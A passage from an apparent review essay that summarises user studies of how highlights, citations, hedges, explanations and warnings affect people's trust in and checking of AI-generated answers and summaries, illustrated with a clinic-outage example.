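
Do and colleagues report that the 87 people who had doubted the answer's accuracy trusted the system more after coloured highlights confirmed that half the answer was wrong, while the 17 who had thought it accurate trusted the system less. But people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, so some of this change could have happened without the highlights. Participants didn't have to judge whether particular claims were true, so the experiment shows only that people felt the highlights helped.

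In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 employees read biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. About 43% of the claims in the biographies were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
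|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Errors highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Accurate parts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Errors removed and replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Errors replaced by vaguer wording | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting the errors did not help. The drop from 78% to 66% could be chance, but people who saw highlighted errors did significantly worse than those who saw either version without errors. This is surprising because the highlights came from human labels, so a reader who rejected whatever was highlighted in orange should have got nearly everything right. Some readers may have taken the colour for emphasis, or checked Wikipedia less because they thought the software had already checked for them, but the experiment can't confirm either explanation.

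The two best versions worked by changing the text. Readers who never saw a false claim couldn't be misled by it, so their higher scores don't show that they had become better at spotting errors. A similar change to the clinic summary would replace "after a faulty update" with "after an update" and remove the mention of the patients.

Both experiments assumed a detector that makes no mistakes. Real detectors miss errors, and a missed error may do more harm when the detector has marked other text. Suppose it marks "leaving patients frustrated" but misses "faulty". A practice manager who sees one orange phrase could reasonably assume that the detector has checked the rest. If the detector shades all the text, it would even shade "faulty" green.

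False alarms cause different problems. A detector might mark "two and a half hours" because the phrase isn't in the notice, and the manager would waste time confirming it. If the software hides doubtful text instead, a false alarm removes a correct fact. Readers can tell that something is missing if the software replaces it with "[..]", but not if it substitutes vaguer wording. Neither experiment tested how readers respond to false alarms.

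Colours that show an AI system's confidence can also lower trust without prompting people to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw low confidence marked in orange, and one version also marked high confidence in green. Both versions reduced trust. People who saw colours also clicked less and spent less time on the results than those who saw plain AI answers. Li and Aral did not test whether people could tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones.

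### Citations

Li and Aral also gave some people answers with references and links. These raised trust on average, and broken links or invented references raised it about as much as valid ones. Analyzed by topic, the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine search topics.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either web pages found by searching for the answer's text or random pages from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

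Ding, Facciani and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the gain they found could be due to chance. In their statistical model, adding a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and making it random lowered trust by 0.27, which leaves a gain of 0.13 over no citation. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.1 for that gain. Li and Aral's much larger experiment is better evidence that bad references can raise trust.

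Readers rarely looked at the citations. They hovered over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and 58% of the people who saw citations never hovered over one. Even hovering overstates how much they checked, because it showed only the citation's web address. People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. Either they hovered because they were already suspicious, or what they saw lowered their opinion of the answer.

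People check sources more when the task depends on it. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people had to decide whether a statement was correct, and they opened the Wikipedia link for more than half of the plain biographies. Links can also improve judgement, as they did in the experiment with the imaginary AI system Theta.

Citations can also make an answer's accuracy seem harder to judge. Do and colleagues' 2024 experiment included a version of the Beyoncé answer with reference numbers pointing to sentences in the Wikipedia paragraph. This version raised trust from 2.6 to 3.4, but people found its accuracy harder to judge than the plain answer's (3.8 out of 7 for ease, against 4.3). Some said the reference numbers overwhelmed or distracted them.

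The bad citations in the experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding, Facciani and colleagues were broken, invented or random. A speculative summary is more likely to have a citation that is relevant but doesn't fully support the claim, such as a link from the word "faulty" to the notice's sentence about the update. A reader who opened it would find the right clinic, update and night, and might not notice that the sentence doesn't mention a fault.

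### Hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance, so these results don't prove that first-person wording works better.

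The strength of a hedge may matter more than whether it is in the first person. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. Each experiment had about 25 participants, so one person accounts for about four percentage points.

| Introduction to the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
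| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The personal "I'm not sure" and the impersonal "It's impossible to say for sure" had the same effect, although both phrases also contain "maybe", which may explain much of that effect. "It's most likely" expresses some doubt, but most people still relied on answers that used it. A reader might therefore treat "The outage was most likely due to a faulty update" almost as fact.

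These figures measure only how often people relied on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues also measured accuracy, which makes their result more useful.

A hedge might also prompt people to check the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, describes a pilot study in which six participants opened the source for 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

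Six people are too few to generalise from, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, these figures imply that people who had not opened the source accepted about 99% of answers with unrelated citations but only 62% of those with matching ones, though they should have had little way to tell the two apart. Do and Geyer did not find that their highlights significantly changed how often people opened the link. They report that Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment also found no evidence that expressions of doubt change how people use sources.

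In all these experiments, the hedge applied to a single answer. A summary contains many claims, so starting the clinic summary with "I'm not sure, but" would also cast doubt on the outage, which the notice clearly states. The hedge helps the reader only if it appears next to the claim about the cause.

### Explanations of where an answer came from

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested plain statements about an answer's sources. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question and said which they trusted more. The better one drew on relevant passages. The other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory without any documents. Workers then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation:

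- **Source attribution** listed the passages behind the better answer and stated that the other "has no traceable origin".
- **Factual grounding** linked each statement in the better answer to a passage and warned that nobody could reliably check the other's claims against sources.
- **Information coverage** stated whether an answer covered several aspects of the topic, and listed what the weaker one left out.

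Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one, most often after seeing links for individual statements (27 cases).

The explanations were always accurate and largely revealed which answer was better, yet workers failed to choose it in 45% of comparisons. Their comments suggest that this was partly because many preferred an answer that was clearer, gave specific examples or was easier to act on. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best, and others relied on what they already knew. "Better" also took sources and coverage into account, so the other answer was not necessarily false.

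The improvement could be smaller in ordinary use. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone judged each pair twice in a row, and being asked again after seeing new information may have encouraged them to change their minds. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, which would have shown how often people switch anyway.

### Warnings

AI products commonly carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared such a line with detailed warnings about using AI for health information. They assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One saw only the generic line. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the AI's reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health.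 Two of these four groups also read cards explaining mechanisms behind the risks, such as the role of probability in how models generate text.

All participants then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.13 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones.

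The explanations of mechanisms had no statistically significant effect on trust (p = 0.071). A second test of the same data gave a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a small effect remains possible. Li and Aral also found that a text explaining how AI search works had no effect on trust on average. Knowing that a model predicts likely words may not help someone decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

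The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI were more confident after reading the cards than similar people who saw only the generic line, while people who enjoyed analytical thinking less were less confident. These patterns come from 15 exploratory tests, so one or two could be due to chance.

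This experiment can't show whether warnings improve judgement, because participants didn't have to tell good advice from bad. Every group saw a warning, so it also doesn't show that the generic warning is useless. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and answer questions about it, which few people would do for a warning in an app.

A specific warning for summaries might be "This summary may add causes that the document does not give." The clinic's manager would then at least know what to look for, but none of these experiments tested a warning like this.

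### When people check, and what stops them

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers each spend half an hour using AI tools on tasks from their own work while thinking aloud. The participants knew the study was about looking for information, but not that it focused on checking.

They tended to check when something clashed with what they knew, when a summary's wording didn't sound like the paper's authors, or when a claim was central to their work. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of a model but let it pass because the error didn't affect her task. She did check where the paper's data came from, because she needed to understand the dataset.

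When participants asked for summaries, they checked selected points if they knew the paper but often accepted the summary if the paper was new to them. Summaries matter most to people who haven't read the paper, and these readers are also the least able to notice when a summary adds something the paper doesn't say.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never reach that point. One successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations in the past confirmed one quotation against the paper, then accepted the next two without checking them.

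Those who did check ran into several obstacles:

- Some links led to the wrong page or an outdated one, and some references did not exist.
- Sources with promising titles turned out not to support the claim, which participants discovered only by opening them.
- The tools had reworded the source, so a text search failed. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing until he or she removed the word "theory".

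The study is small, and it will have missed many decisions not to check, because people often make them without saying anything. But its account fits what participants wrote after a larger experiment on medical questions, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Many checked because they knew AI makes mistakes, and broken links made some more suspicious. Others wrote that they simply trusted the AI. Several who saw uncertainty scores complained that they didn't know how the system had calculated them.

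The clinic's "faulty update" would set off few of these triggers, because it agrees with what most people know about software and sounds like something a clinic might write. Searching the notice for "faulty" would find nothing, but so would searching for "two and a half hours", which is a fair inference. The manager has to read the notice to tell the two apart. That takes a few seconds for three sentences, but much longer for a 40-page report.

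### Three aids for the clinic summary

The table shows three ways a designer could help readers judge the claim that the update was faulty, with the closest evidence for each.

| Aid | In the clinic summary | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured mark | "faulty" in orange | Do and Geyer, errors highlighted in biographies | 66% correct judgements, against 78% for plain text; could be chance |
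| Citation | A link to the notice's sentence about the update | Li and Aral, valid and invalid references | More trust, whether or not the references were valid |
| Plain sentence | "The notice does not give a cause." | Łajewska and Balog, statements about an answer's sources | Better answer trusted more in 165 of 300 comparisons, against 84 without |

The coloured mark shows where the problem is but not what it is. A reader could take it to mean that the notice contradicts the word, that the notice doesn't mention it, or that the model was uncertain. With the citation, the reader can find out by checking the source, whereas the sentence states what is missing.

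The results in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three aids. Do and colleagues had the same people rate colours and reference numbers on the Beyoncé answer, and the colours scored higher for ease of judging accuracy (4.3 to 4.9 out of 7, against 3.8). These ratings are opinions about the designs and don't show whether people judged correctly. None of these experiments compared a plain sentence with either a coloured mark or a citation. The statements Łajewska and Balog tested also described whole answers, whereas the clinic's sentence concerns one claim in a summary that is otherwise mostly sound.

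The sentence also has a practical drawback. Software that can reliably detect that the notice gives no cause could delete "faulty" instead, and in Do and Geyer's experiment people did better with corrected text than with marked errors. The sentence would still help a reader who wants to know the cause and would otherwise go looking for it.

To compare the aids fairly, researchers would have to include cases where the software is wrong, such as when it leaves "faulty" unmarked or marks "two and a half hours" in orange. They could then ask readers which claims the notice supports.
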